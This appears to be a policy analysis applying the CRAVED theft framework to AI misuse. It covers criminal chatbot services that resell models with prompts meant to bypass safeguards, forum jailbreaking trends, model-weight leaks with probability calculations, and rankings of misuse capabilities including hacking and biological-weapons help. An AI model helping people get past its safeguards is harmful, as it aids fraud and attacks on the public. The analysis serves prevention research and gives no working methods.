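| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Apparently an open-weight model without safeguards | Still working |
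| WormGPT | €109 a month | Not established | The seller had announced its closure, citing media pressure |

Most of these sellers were reselling somebody else's model, usually with instructions meant to get round its safeguards. As a result, OpenAI put three services out of business just by retiring two old models.

Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT over less than two months, enough for fewer than 250 monthly subscriptions. The number of people who used the service was probably lower still, because Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and never received access. The same happened with two other services, and customers complained on forums of similar treatment.

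Two of the chatbots produced malicious code that passed basic technical checks and that virus scanners missed. But such code may still be of little use to a beginner who cannot adapt it or tell what has gone wrong. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners succeeding with criminal chatbots, and many reviewers on the forums thought the products were not very useful. People claiming to have made one well-known chatbot admitted that anyone could get similar or better results from ChatGPT by bypassing its safeguards. They said their product ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that was free to download.

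Interest in these products has faded since early 2024. Forum members began trying to bypass the safeguards of ordinary chatbots instead, but from late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some then switched to open-weight models, which they found slower and generally much worse. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of much of the alarm about AI, concluded that safeguards were making it harder for beginners to misuse AI on a large scale.

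Forum posts have their own bias, because people with a profitable method have good reason to keep quiet about it. The study also did not cover governments or serious organised crime. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums would be eager to advertise any real success with AI. This argument is persuasive for people who sell tools, but less so for gangs that keep their tools to themselves.

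### Weak points in the trade

Criminals were selling stolen card numbers online long before they sold AI accounts, and the two trades work in much the same way. *The online stolen data market* (Hutchings and Holt, 2016) describes how a seller advertises on a forum, agrees terms in private and usually wants payment before delivery. The buyer cannot go to court if the goods are bad, so forums provide reviews, moderators who test samples, and sometimes a third party who holds the money until the goods arrive.

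If buyers stop trusting reviews, sellers of good card numbers cannot charge more than cheats do, and may leave the market. One team of researchers has proposed two ways to spread distrust. The police could post false complaints about real sellers, or they could invent sellers, give them good reviews and then fail to deliver. Hutchings and Holt point out that the invented praise could backfire, because sellers with good reviews charge more, and that the public might object to the police taking money for goods they never meant to supply. They also suggest publicising real dangers, such as hidden code in criminal software that sends the stolen data back to its author. Sellers of AI access have already done much to spread distrust by cheating their customers.

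Sellers also depend on payment companies and website hosts. American prosecutors helped close two digital currencies, e-gold and Liberty Reserve, that criminals had allegedly used. Hosts can take a site down, but some do not act, and a removed site may reappear in a country with looser rules. Besides the services for sale, Lin and colleagues found 198 free chatbots that would help with cybercrime, hosted on two public platforms. They reported the chatbots to the platforms in late 2023, and 150 were still available in March 2024.

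Hutchings and Holt set out options that nobody had properly tested. They also warn of displacement. When British banks introduced chip and PIN cards, fraudsters moved to purchases made without the card present.

### Would market reduction work for AI?

Market reduction should work fairly well against stolen access. Sellers have to keep finding customers, so they must advertise where investigators can see them. The provider can also make the goods worthless after the sale, which Sutton's police could not do. A buyer whose stolen account stops working the next day will blame the seller and may say so in a review.

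Buying up stolen accounts would be riskier. Banks reportedly buy stolen card numbers to find out which cards to cancel, and an AI company could do the same with its customers' credentials. But each purchase pays a thief, and the Birmingham sting suggests that a reliable new buyer could encourage more theft. A standing offer to buy stolen accounts might have that effect, though a few test purchases probably wouldn't.

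The approach will have less effect on customers who are not criminals. A campaign about the misery caused by theft is unlikely to deter a researcher who cannot get a model legally where he lives. Cheaper or wider legal access would reduce that demand more directly, though a company may have legal or security reasons for excluding certain countries. Sutton and colleagues similarly suggested making legitimate second-hand household goods easier to get.

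Market reduction is much less useful against the theft of weights. Anyone can download open weights for free, so no one has to buy them. The weights of a leading closed model could be worth a great deal to a rival company or a government, but the thief might already work for that buyer, or need to sell only once. The police would then have no advertisements to follow and no regular customers to scare off. The threat of punishment might still deter a company from buying, because it has assets to lose and would have to hide where its model came from, but it would probably not deter a government.

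Hosting and payment matter again when someone sells a service that runs on stolen or open weights. FreedomGPT's customers could apparently have downloaded its model for free, but they paid to avoid running it themselves. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar pattern across cybercrime, where many sellers stopped selling tools that customers found hard to use and began renting out access with support. Closing such a service removes the convenience, which matters most to the least skilled customers, but does not remove the underlying model.

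### Selling the tool or selling what it makes

Many offenders never sell an AI capability. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, people mostly discussed how to fit AI into a way of making money, such as fraud or filling websites with text to attract visitors from search engines. The forums had no real market in AI instructions for writing malware, and no serious malware with a built-in language model was for sale. When people asked for AI-driven bots to gather data from shopping sites, others generally told them to use an ordinary AI company's product.

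Anyone ranking capabilities therefore has to specify what is being sold. Stolen chatbot accounts are easy to sell, but the ability to translate scam messages has almost no resale value because anyone can get it cheaply. If "disposable" meant only resale of the tool, translation would score close to zero, even though scam networks use it heavily. It is better to score separately how easily an offender can sell the capability and how easily he can turn its output into money.

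The second score is closer to what Clarke meant when he linked ease of sale to the amount of theft. Hughes and colleagues list cashing out among the dull tasks that often stop a cybercrime business from growing. A fraudster who floods a streaming service with AI-generated music can profit without selling his music generator, as long as the service keeps paying him royalties.

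## Where the analogy fails: copying leaves the original in place

When a burglar sells a stolen television, one household has lost a set and another has gained one. When somebody sells a copy of a model's weights, the developer, the seller and the buyer all end up with the file, and any of them can copy it again. A critic could build a serious objection to CRAVED on this difference:

1. CRAVED describes *rival goods*, which only one party can hold or use at a time, such as bicycles.
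2. Model weights are not rival, because any number of people can run copies of the same file at once.
3. The attributes that lead thieves to take one kind of good over and over are a poor guide to a good that somebody has to take only once.
4. CRAVED is therefore a poor guide to the misuse of AI capabilities.

The claim about weights is true. The claim about CRAVED is nearly true, since Clarke worked mostly from figures on burglary, shoplifting and car theft, crimes in which the owner loses what the thief gains. The conclusion is the weakest, because offenders can take a capability in several ways and only some involve weights.

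### What makes a good rival

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had to define rivalry when it considered who can own digital things. According to *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*, a news article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission defines a resource as rivalrous if one person's use of it necessarily hampers anyone else who wants to use it in the same way at the same time.

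The legal scholar Stuart Green illustrates the idea with someone who sneaks into a lecture without paying. If the hall is full, the intruder takes a seat from a paying customer, but if it is half empty, the speaker loses very little. *In Defense of Specialized Theft Statutes* (Gray and Jones, 2013) describes how Green asked 172 new law students about similar cases involving the theft of a $50 exam preparation course. Fifty-six percent thought it worse to steal the course as a printed book than as an electronic file, and 41 percent saw no difference.

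Any number of people can use the same model weights, but the computers that run a hosted model have limited capacity. A thief who uses a stolen account may exhaust an allowance that its owner has paid for.

Some digital goods are fully rival. According to the British government's factsheet on the *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill* (2025), crypto-tokens, unlike other data, cannot be duplicated or spent twice. The Law Commission's *Digital assets as personal property* (2024) adds that a thief can take a token from its holder, as with a car or a watch. CRAVED should therefore fit token theft about as well as it fits cash theft.

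The bill became law in December 2025. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, the Act confirms that a thing can be property without fitting either of the traditional legal categories, and leaves the courts to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission expects that ordinary digital files usually will not qualify. A file of model weights probably will not either.

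### How courts have treated copying

The court in *Oxford v Moss* held that a student had not stolen the information in an exam paper. He had not stolen the paper either, because he had always meant to give it back. The Press' *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* (1978) reports that one of the judges still thought his conduct deserved condemnation and that any layman would call it cheating.

The university still lost the ability to test him fairly with those questions. Field (2013) writes in *Crimes Involving Intangible Property* that owners whose documents are copied may keep the originals but lose control of the contents, and perhaps the advantages that came with that control. Similarly, a developer whose weights leak can go on selling access to the model but can no longer decide who uses it or for what.

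American courts faced a similar problem over trading software. Sergey Aleynikov earned $400,000 a year as a programmer on Goldman Sachs's high-speed trading system. In 2009 he accepted a job worth over $1 million a year at a start-up that wanted its own system within six months, although building one usually takes years. On his last day at Goldman, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of its code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. The FBI arrested him four weeks later. A jury convicted him of two federal crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

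In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reversed both convictions. One of the laws covered stolen "goods, wares, merchandise", and the court held that Aleynikov had not stolen any, because he took no physical object and Goldman could still use its code. The other law protected only trade secrets connected with products made for sale or placed on the market, and Goldman had never intended to sell its system. Field notes that Congress has since widened that law to cover services used in commerce, which ought to include a hosted AI model.

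Samarth Agrawal had taken similar trading code, but he printed it out. The Second Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Agrawal*. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013), a law firm's commentary, attributes the two cases' different outcomes to his use of a printer.

New York State then prosecuted Aleynikov for the same upload under its own law, and in 2018 its highest court upheld his conviction. According to New York Appellate Digest's *Conviction for Unlawful Use of Secret Scientific Material* (2018), the judges accepted that the copy on the German server was physical because stored code takes up space on a disk. They also held that someone can intend to "appropriate" a secret without intending to deprive its owner of it.

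These decisions depended on the wording of particular statutes, so they can't settle how well CRAVED applies to copied goods. But the distinction between appropriating and depriving is useful here, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need to deprive the developer of anything. Figures on stolen goods cover only cases in which thieves appropriated the goods and also deprived the owner of them.

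### What happens to the six attributes

Copying affects the CRAVED criteria differently depending on whether a developer still controls the weights or copies are already circulating. The table gives new judgements on each attribute.

| Attribute | Person who first copies guarded weights | Everyone else, once copies are free |
|---|---|---|
| Concealable | Helped by the fact that nothing goes missing | Need to hide only the use |
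| Removable | Has to get the file out | Need only a computer that can run it |
| Available | Has to reach one of a few holders | Can find more copies as more people take them |
| Valuable | Gains from use or sale | Gain from use only |
| Enjoyable | May enjoy the use, and having what others lack | May enjoy the use |
| Disposable | May want a buyer, but can give copies away | Cannot sell the file, but may sell what it makes |

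"Valuable" and "enjoyable" apply best to capabilities that can be copied. A fraudster gains as much from a cloned voice whether he is the only person with the model or one of a million, at least until victims grow suspicious. "Removable" and "concealable" apply less well, because only the first person to take the model has to get the file out and hide the theft. Later users still care about running the model and hiding what they do with it.

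Stealing a bicycle from a rack leaves one fewer for the next thief, but copying a weights file makes it more "Available", because each person who copies it becomes another possible source.

The "disposable" criterion changes most. A thief who has nowhere to sell televisions soon stops taking them, but a copied file can reach millions of people without anyone paying for it. Gray and Jones discuss the comparable case of Aaron Swartz, an activist who downloaded more than four million articles from JSTOR, an archive that charges for access. JSTOR still had all its articles, and they argue that it would have lost little if he had kept his copies to himself. If he had given them away on a competing website, the damage to its property interests would have been severe and permanent.

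Carmen Ortiz, the federal prosecutor in that case, said that victims suffer equally whether a thief sells what he has taken or gives it away. Giving away stolen model weights is probably worse than selling them, because a company that has paid for them has good reason to keep them from its competitors, so fewer people can misuse them. A low resale price, which would protect a food processor from theft, may therefore be a sign that copies of a model are widely available.

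### A saturated market

Copying also reverses saturation, the last stage of Felson's product life cycle. Thieves lost interest in video recorders at that stage because nearly everyone had one and new ones were cheap.

The early stages fit AI fairly well. Felson thought thieves take few brand-new products partly because such products can be hard to use. A capability that only experts can run will likewise attract few offenders, and many more will use it once somebody builds a convenient tool. Clarke also expected thieves to take up an improved version of a familiar product faster than something entirely new. This seems likely for AI too, since a fraudster who already uses one voice-cloning model can switch to a better one without changing the rest of his routine.

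Once a capability reaches saturation, people stop stealing it, just as they stopped stealing video recorders. Nobody needs to break into a company for a voice-cloning model when good ones are free. But while stealing a video recorder was the whole crime against its owner, the crime against a grandparent begins when a fraudster uses the model, and saturation lets the fraudster get it for free.

The usual remedy for theft can therefore backfire. Clarke reports Sutton's suggestion that manufacturers might discourage theft of a hot new product by cutting its price sooner. A company that did this with voice cloning might have fewer stolen accounts, but it would also make fraud cheaper.

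Saturation may still reduce misuse by using up the supply of easy victims. Many fraudsters can use the same model, but only one can take a given pensioner's savings. A grandmother who has already had three calls from people posing as her grandson is also more likely to ring him before she sends money. A measure based on the model's price or scarcity will miss this limit because it comes from the victims.

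### One leak is enough

Thefts add up differently from copies. Suppose a station rack holds *S* bicycles, and local thieves will spend *E* hours in total stealing them, at *h* hours per theft. They can steal at most *S* or *E*/*h* bicycles, whichever is smaller. With 40 bicycles, 60 hours and two hours per theft, the limit is 30. Better locks that double the time per theft reduce it to 15.

Extra security on a weights file makes the first copy harder to get, which may delay or prevent the theft. But it doesn't slow copying afterwards, so the important quantity is the chance that at least one copy ever leaks.

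Suppose *n* organisations hold the weights, and each has a chance *p* of leaking them in a given year. The chance that one holder does not leak them is 1 − *p*. If the holders are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With ten holders and a 2 percent chance each, this is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 percent. Over several years, the exponent becomes the number of holders times the number of years. All the percentages here are invented because nobody has good figures for *p*.

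| Holders | 2% each, one year | 2% each, five years | 0.5% each, one year | 0.5% each, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 64% | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | 22% | 71% |

If ten jewellers each hold a tenth of a collection and each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing their share to burglars, they will lose on average 2 percent of the collection a year. A burglary at one shop leaves the other nine shares untouched. But when ten companies hold the same model weights, a leak from any one of them can put the whole model into circulation, however well the others guard their copies.

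Independence means that a leak at one holder doesn't change the chance of a leak at another. But the holders may use the same security software, so that one flaw exposes them all. If each still had a 2 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 2 percent if they always leaked together, and 20 percent if no two could leak in the same year. The true figure must lie between these limits. Sharing software doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because attackers have more reason to look for a flaw that works against ten companies, and that may raise *p* for all of them.

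Some holders are also more likely to leak the weights than others. If nine holders each have a 0.5 percent chance of a leak and the tenth has a 10 percent chance, the overall chance is about 14 percent. Taking the weights away from the tenth would reduce the overall chance to just over 4 percent. Attackers can look for the weakest holder, so each new organisation with a copy gives them another option. Meta and Mistral had both given model files to selected outsiders before the leaks that RAND counted.

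### No way to take it back

When police return a stolen car, the thief no longer has it, but someone who returns a file may have kept a copy. Swartz gave back the articles he had downloaded, and JSTOR took no legal action, but anyone in JSTOR's position has to trust that no other copy exists.

A developer may not know that its weights have leaked, since its own file is still in place. A developer with no known leaks should therefore be cautious about concluding that its *p* is low.

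Owners of physical goods can sometimes make them useless after a theft. Clarke describes Pease's idea for digital televisions that would check a broadcast list of stolen sets and switch off if they found their own number. A provider can disable a stolen AI account in much the same way. But someone with a copy of the weights chooses the software that runs them, and can leave out any such check.

Lawful release is just as hard to reverse. If a developer regrets publishing a model's weights, taking down the download page won't delete the copies that people already have. A developer that withholds the weights makes honest users wait, but it can still publish them later if its fears turn out to be exaggerated.

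### Copied goods that still fit

Clarke and Newman had already applied CRAVED beyond physical goods when they argued that information is a hot product. Information is the main ingredient of what online businesses trade in, criminals often target it, and it is easy to hide, move and reach. If they are right, CRAVED depends less on rivalry than the objection assumes.

Three CRAVED attributes help to explain why Aleynikov took the code. It was valuable to a firm in a hurry, removable because he could send it abroad from his desk, and concealable because he could encrypt it and delete his command history. For guarded weights, the same attributes should influence *p*, the chance that somebody takes the first copy.

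But Clarke and Newman's argument makes ranking harder. If nearly all information is easy to hide and move, those attributes explain why criminals like information in general, but they do little to separate one file from another. A ranking would then depend mostly on the remaining attributes, and the evidence on value is discouraging. Leukfeldt and Yar found that visibility clearly affected who fell victim to six kinds of cybercrime, while value had almost no effect. They studied victims rather than files, though, so a study of what thieves copy might find something different.

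Cloned phones and stolen card numbers are better evidence that CRAVED can apply to copied goods. In both cases the owner keeps the original, yet criminals keep stealing and need buyers for what they take, as burglars do. This is because a card number gives access to somebody's money, which only one person can spend, and the bank can cancel the number, so a criminal who wants to keep spending has to get another one.

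The Second Circuit's opinion in Aleynikov's case mentions numerical codes that truck drivers used to collect money at truck stops. Another appeals court had held that the codes were information, not goods. A thief could copy such a code without removing anything, but the money it gave access to would run out. Stolen AI accounts similarly give access to a service that somebody has to pay for and that the provider can cut off, so thieves have to keep stealing more of them.

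### How much a leaked model is worth

Nobody can cancel model weights the way a bank cancels card numbers, but one limit on their value to offenders is the cost of running the model. Although many people can hold copies of the same file, each needs computing hardware that others cannot use at the same time. This cost matters for the largest models but hardly at all for small ones, such as those that clone voices.

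A leaked model also becomes outdated, because the thief gets none of the later improvements. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, a leak of the best closed model gives offenders its capabilities roughly six months before they could legally download a comparable model. Much of the extra harm from the leak would have to come in that period.

How much this ageing helps depends on the crime. Hackers compete with defenders who fix weaknesses, often with the help of newer models, so an old model will gradually find fewer weaknesses in well-maintained software. A fraudster's targets do not become harder to deceive in the same way, so a leaked model that writes convincing letters or imitates a voice may stay useful for many years.

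### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone may download a copy, so nobody has to steal or sell one, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. A ranking of capabilities in such a model should ignore how hard the file is to steal and its resale price.

The objection applies fully to stolen weights only after the first copy gets out. Until then, CRAVED can help a developer judge which of its models thieves will want most and how they might take it. But a developer can't check such a forecast the way a shop can, because a shop sees hundreds of thefts a year and a developer may see none before a serious one.

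The objection largely fails for hosted access, whether the offender pays for his account or steals it. He keeps the answers he has already received, but each new one comes from the provider's computers, so he has to keep returning, and the provider has repeated chances to notice and stop him. A thief who wants to make a living from stolen accounts also needs buyers. CRAVED works here much as it does for cloned phones.

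Distillation begins with access to a hosted model and ends with a new set of weights. While a company is still collecting the hosted model's answers, the provider can close the company's accounts and leave it with an incomplete copy. Once the new model works, the provider has no control over it.

The objection will apply to more capabilities as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones, because no provider can cut off people who run a model themselves.

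## A worked ranking of six AI capabilities

Researchers have ranked crimes involving AI before, though not with CRAVED. In February 2019, University College London's centre for research on future crime helped run a two-day workshop where 31 people rated crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. Fourteen were academics, ten came from public bodies such as the police and the Home Office, and seven worked for private companies. Their ratings are now useful mainly as old forecasts, but their method dealt with several problems that a CRAVED ranking also faces.

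### How the workshop ranked crimes

Small groups of delegates rated each crime on four dimensions. Harm meant damage to victims or society, and delegates had to rate it as if the crime had succeeded, so that an unlikely crime would not look less harmful than it was. Criminal profit meant whatever the criminal hoped to gain, such as money, terror or the ruin of someone's reputation. Achievability meant how feasible the crime would be. The fourth dimension was confusingly named defeatability, although a high rating meant the crime would be hard to stop.

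For each dimension, a group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a grid of 16 squares. The seven columns had room for one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes, so only one crime could take the top place. This method, a simple form of *Q-sorting*, makes people pick out the extremes. In Project MARC, where raters didn't have to spread out their ratings, the totals for many products were nearly the same. The drawback is that a rating shows only how a crime compares with the others on the grid, so one crime would take the top place even if all 16 were trivial.

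The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' scores and put the four dimensions on a common scale. After merging similar crimes, they had 18 and gave each a combined score:

min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how much its success would matter. The formula takes the smaller sum, so a crime scores high only if both sums are high. A crime with sums of 3 and 0.5 scores 0.5, while a crime with sums of 1 and 1 scores 1.

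Audio and video impersonation came first. The other crimes in the top group were using driverless vehicles as weapons, phishing messages tailored to each victim, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, and AI-written fake news. Forged art and music came last.

The delegates were right about impersonation and tailored messages, which fraudsters now use routinely. They were less clearly right about fake news. Propagandists use AI, but the two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed drew little attention. Terrorists do not appear to have taken up driverless cars.

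The delegates put AI-driven cyberattacks in the middle group because they were unsure whether such attacks were achievable. That rating is out of date. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability it tracks. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

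The delegates assumed criminals would want to forge music and art that buyers would accept as genuine, and doubted that AI could do it. They did not foresee that fraudsters would want mediocre tracks in bulk to collect royalties. They had no separate category for fake sexual images. They rated AI-assisted stalking low because it harms one person at a time, and generally gave more weight to crimes that could affect whole groups or societies.

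### Scoring the capabilities for a fraudster

The workshop ranked crimes, while CRAVED ranks the things offenders want to obtain. This example assumes a fraudster in December 2026 who wants money, has a gaming computer and ordinary computer skills, and has never worked in a laboratory.

The table scores each capability from 0 to 3 on each attribute, where 0 means it hardly has the attribute and 3 means it has it very strongly. "Disposable" has two possible scores, and the table uses the one for turning output into money. The scores are illustrative judgements, and they are *ordinal*, so a 2 is higher than a 1 but not necessarily twice as high. Adding them treats every step as equal, which is an assumption made for convenience.

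| Capability | C | R | A | V | E | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam text | 3: looks like honest letters | 3: a small model is enough | 3: free and easy to use | 3: saves much writing and translation | 0: is a chore | 2: pays when victims do | 14 |
| Voice cloning | 3: victims seldom have a recording | 3: runs on a home computer | 3: cheap and needs little skill | 2: persuades some extra victims | 0: is only a means to money | 2: pays when victims do | 13 |
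| Sexualised image editing | 2: private to make, but blackmail victims see it | 3: runs on a gaming computer | 3: many easy tools exist | 1: helps mainly with blackmail | 1: he may want some images himself | 1: free tools leave few paying customers | 11 |
| Mass music generation | 1: streaming services can detect it | 2: runs at home, but hosted services are better | 3: cheap and needs no musical skill | 2: supplies tracks but not listeners | 0: he never listens to them | 3: royalties need no buyer | 11 |
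| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 1: providers can spot many requests | 1: open models trail and need a server | 1: safeguards, cost and some skill | 3: makes theft and extortion possible | 1: some people enjoy the challenge | 3: stolen data has ready buyers | 10 |
| Help with biological weapons | 1: filters look for such requests | 1: open models trail and need a server | 0: needs a laboratory and training | 0: is no use for fraud | 0: gives him no pleasure | 0: he has no market for it | 2 |

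The totals separate biological weapons from the other five capabilities, but don't separate those five very well from one another. Scam text leads voice cloning by one point, and the two would tie if voice cloning scored 3 for value.

The position of software flaws is just as uncertain. Someone who accepts Anthropic's argument that hacking no longer takes much skill might raise "available" to 2, which would bring the total level with images and music at 11. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes misuse through stolen business accounts, which is hard to detect if the provider cannot monitor the traffic. For a fraudster with such an account, "concealable" might also deserve a 2, and both changes together would move software flaws into third place with 12.

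Scam text and voice cloning are also prominent in the published record of misuse, but this agreement is weak evidence for the ranking because the capabilities were scored after that record was published.

### Changing the assumptions

Clarke's emphasis on ease of sale is a reason to give "disposable" more weight. Doubling it adds three points to music and software flaws, two to scam text and voice cloning, and one to image editing. Music, which had tied with image editing, then ranks above it, as do software flaws, which had ranked below it. Scam text and voice cloning still rank highest.

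The next test replaces the fraudster with a terrorist of similar skill who wants to kill many people. He does not care about resale, so "disposable" becomes 0 for all six capabilities. Suppose "valuable" is 2 for scam text (now useful for recruitment and propaganda), software flaws and biological weapons, 1 for voice cloning, and 0 for image editing and music. "Enjoyable" also falls to 0 for image editing. Simply adding the scores still puts image editing third, with 8 points for being easy to get, use and hide, although the terrorist neither needs it nor enjoys it.

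This is a fault in the scoring method. A capability needs some appeal before ease of access can matter, so a better rule excludes any capability that scores 0 for both "valuable" and "enjoyable". The table below applies that rule to every case.

The last test again uses the fraudster, but assumes that a developer has published the weights of the best model for finding software flaws and helping with biological weapons. Good open-weight models already exist for the other four capabilities, so their scores stay the same. For software flaws, "concealable", "removable" and "available" each rise from 1 to 2, because the fraudster no longer faces a provider's logs and refusals, though he still has to rent a server.

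| Capability | Fraudster | Fraudster, "disposable" doubled | Terrorist | Fraudster, best weights published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam text | 14 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Voice cloning | 13 | 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Sexualised image editing | 11 | 12 | No appeal | 11 |
| Mass music generation | 11 | 14 | No appeal | 11 |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 10 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| Help with biological weapons | No appeal | No appeal | 4 | No appeal |

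For the terrorist, software flaws and biological weapons both move above image editing and music, which reverses the order of four pairs. Publishing the weights reverses two more, because software flaws move above image editing and music. It also brings software flaws into a tie with voice cloning. No other pair changes order in these tests.

Software flaws move the most in the ranking, because limited access is the main constraint on their misuse. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage before offensive abilities spread widely. Publishing the weights of the most capable models would shorten that period.

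The terrorist's scores also depend on his training. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in September that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of this kind. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people Anthropic blocked were scientists, whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", though this does not establish that they meant to build a weapon. A terrorist with a biologist's training and a laboratory might score biological help at 2 for "available" and 3 for "valuable", which would raise its total from 4 to 7, above the 6 for software flaws.

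The order would change again for other offenders. For someone who wants to humiliate a former partner, image editing might score 3 for both value and enjoyment. Even if it scored 0 for "disposable", it would total 14. If scam text and voice cloning scored 1 for both value and enjoyment, each would total only 11. A developer that used only the fraudster's ranking would miss one of the most common reasons for misusing an image model.

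### Adding severity

CRAVED leaves out severity, which therefore needs its own scale. Here 0 means a small loss to each of many people, 1 a serious financial loss, 2 lasting personal harm that money cannot easily repair, and 3 many deaths or enormous economic damage. The grades describe a plausible bad outcome from one successful misuse, not how likely it is.

| Capability | Place for the fraudster | Severity | A plausible bad outcome |
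|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | No appeal | 3 | An epidemic |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 5th | 3 | Hospitals or power supplies stop working |
| Sexualised image editing | Joint 3rd | 2 | Lasting humiliation or blackmail |
| Scam text | 1st | 1 | A pensioner loses her savings |
| Voice cloning | 2nd | 1 | A pensioner loses her savings |
| Mass music generation | Joint 3rd | 0 | Honest musicians each lose a little income |

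The six capabilities form 15 pairs. Ranking them by severity reverses the fraudster's order in ten pairs and keeps it in two. The other three are tied in one of the rankings. The severity grades are as debatable as the CRAVED scores, particularly putting sexual images above the loss of savings. But the two rankings would still largely conflict after most reasonable changes, because the capabilities that could kill many people are the ones this fraudster finds hardest to use or has no reason to want.

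Multiplying the two scores would mean very little because they are ordinal, and it can rank a rare catastrophe too low. Scam text would get 14 × 1 = 14, and biological help would get 2 × 3 = 6 using its original total. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-written scams take £3,000 from each of 100,000 victims in a year, a total of £300 million. Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted biological attack costing £1 trillion. The average annual loss from the attack is then £1 billion, more than three times the loss from the scams.

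### How AI companies decide which capabilities are dangerous

The leading AI companies begin with severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the capabilities it tracks most closely:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
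- The outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The three areas that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Of the six ranked capabilities, only the two that appeal least to the fraudster fall within these areas. Scam text and voice cloning would probably not meet the severity condition, no matter how popular they became.

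Like a CRAVED score, OpenAI's test for biological weapons depends on who the user is. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one itself when connected to suitable equipment.

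Anthropic makes a similar distinction in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. One threshold concerns help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other concerns models that could replace rare specialists, and it covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The remaining thresholds cover AI systems that might commit sabotage and AI that automates research. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The two companies' lists therefore differ on software flaws, even though both start from catastrophic harm.

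Such lists leave out much ordinary misuse. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, choosing to handle it through rules for its models and products and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, does include harmful manipulation, but OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

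That second framework has a lower bar for severe harm, which includes material contributions to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The single-incident limit matters for fraud because if 100,000 people each lose $10,000 to separate scams, the losses total $1 billion but no one scam comes close to the bar.

Anthropic likewise deals with most everyday misuse through its rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers rules on fake accounts, fabricated news sites and similar deception into one section that covers both political and commercial campaigns. CRAVED is most useful for this kind of misuse. A company with limited staff could use it to choose which permitted capabilities to watch first, after dealing separately with any that could cause a catastrophe.

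The companies' thresholds have a practical advantage over a CRAVED total because the frameworks attach actions to them. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of Astra's test results, and that it would revise the framework. A CRAVED total of 13 doesn't commit anyone to act, and nothing in Clarke's work suggests which total should trigger action.

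### Estimating risk in numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise the companies' frameworks because a company can pass or fail a capability threshold without anyone knowing how much harm to expect. In their view, the frameworks measure a source of risk but not the risk itself, and often overlook how attackers behave.

Their alternative has six steps. The modellers choose representative scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose indicators of what a model can do, such as test scores, estimate how each part of the scenario changes as those scores rise, and combine the estimates into a range for the total harm. Data are scarce, so most of the numbers come from experts, who give a best guess and a range for each quantity. The modellers use a computer to draw thousands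 of random values from those ranges and estimate the uncertainty in the total.

For cyberattacks, the calculation multiplies four quantities:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £50,000. The annual damage is £5 million. If AI raises the success rate to 6 percent and changes nothing else, the damage rises to £6 million. But if the same tool also attracts another 100 groups and doubles the number of attempts per group, it reaches £18 million. Most of that increase comes from more people attacking more often, which a test of the model's hacking skill would not measure.

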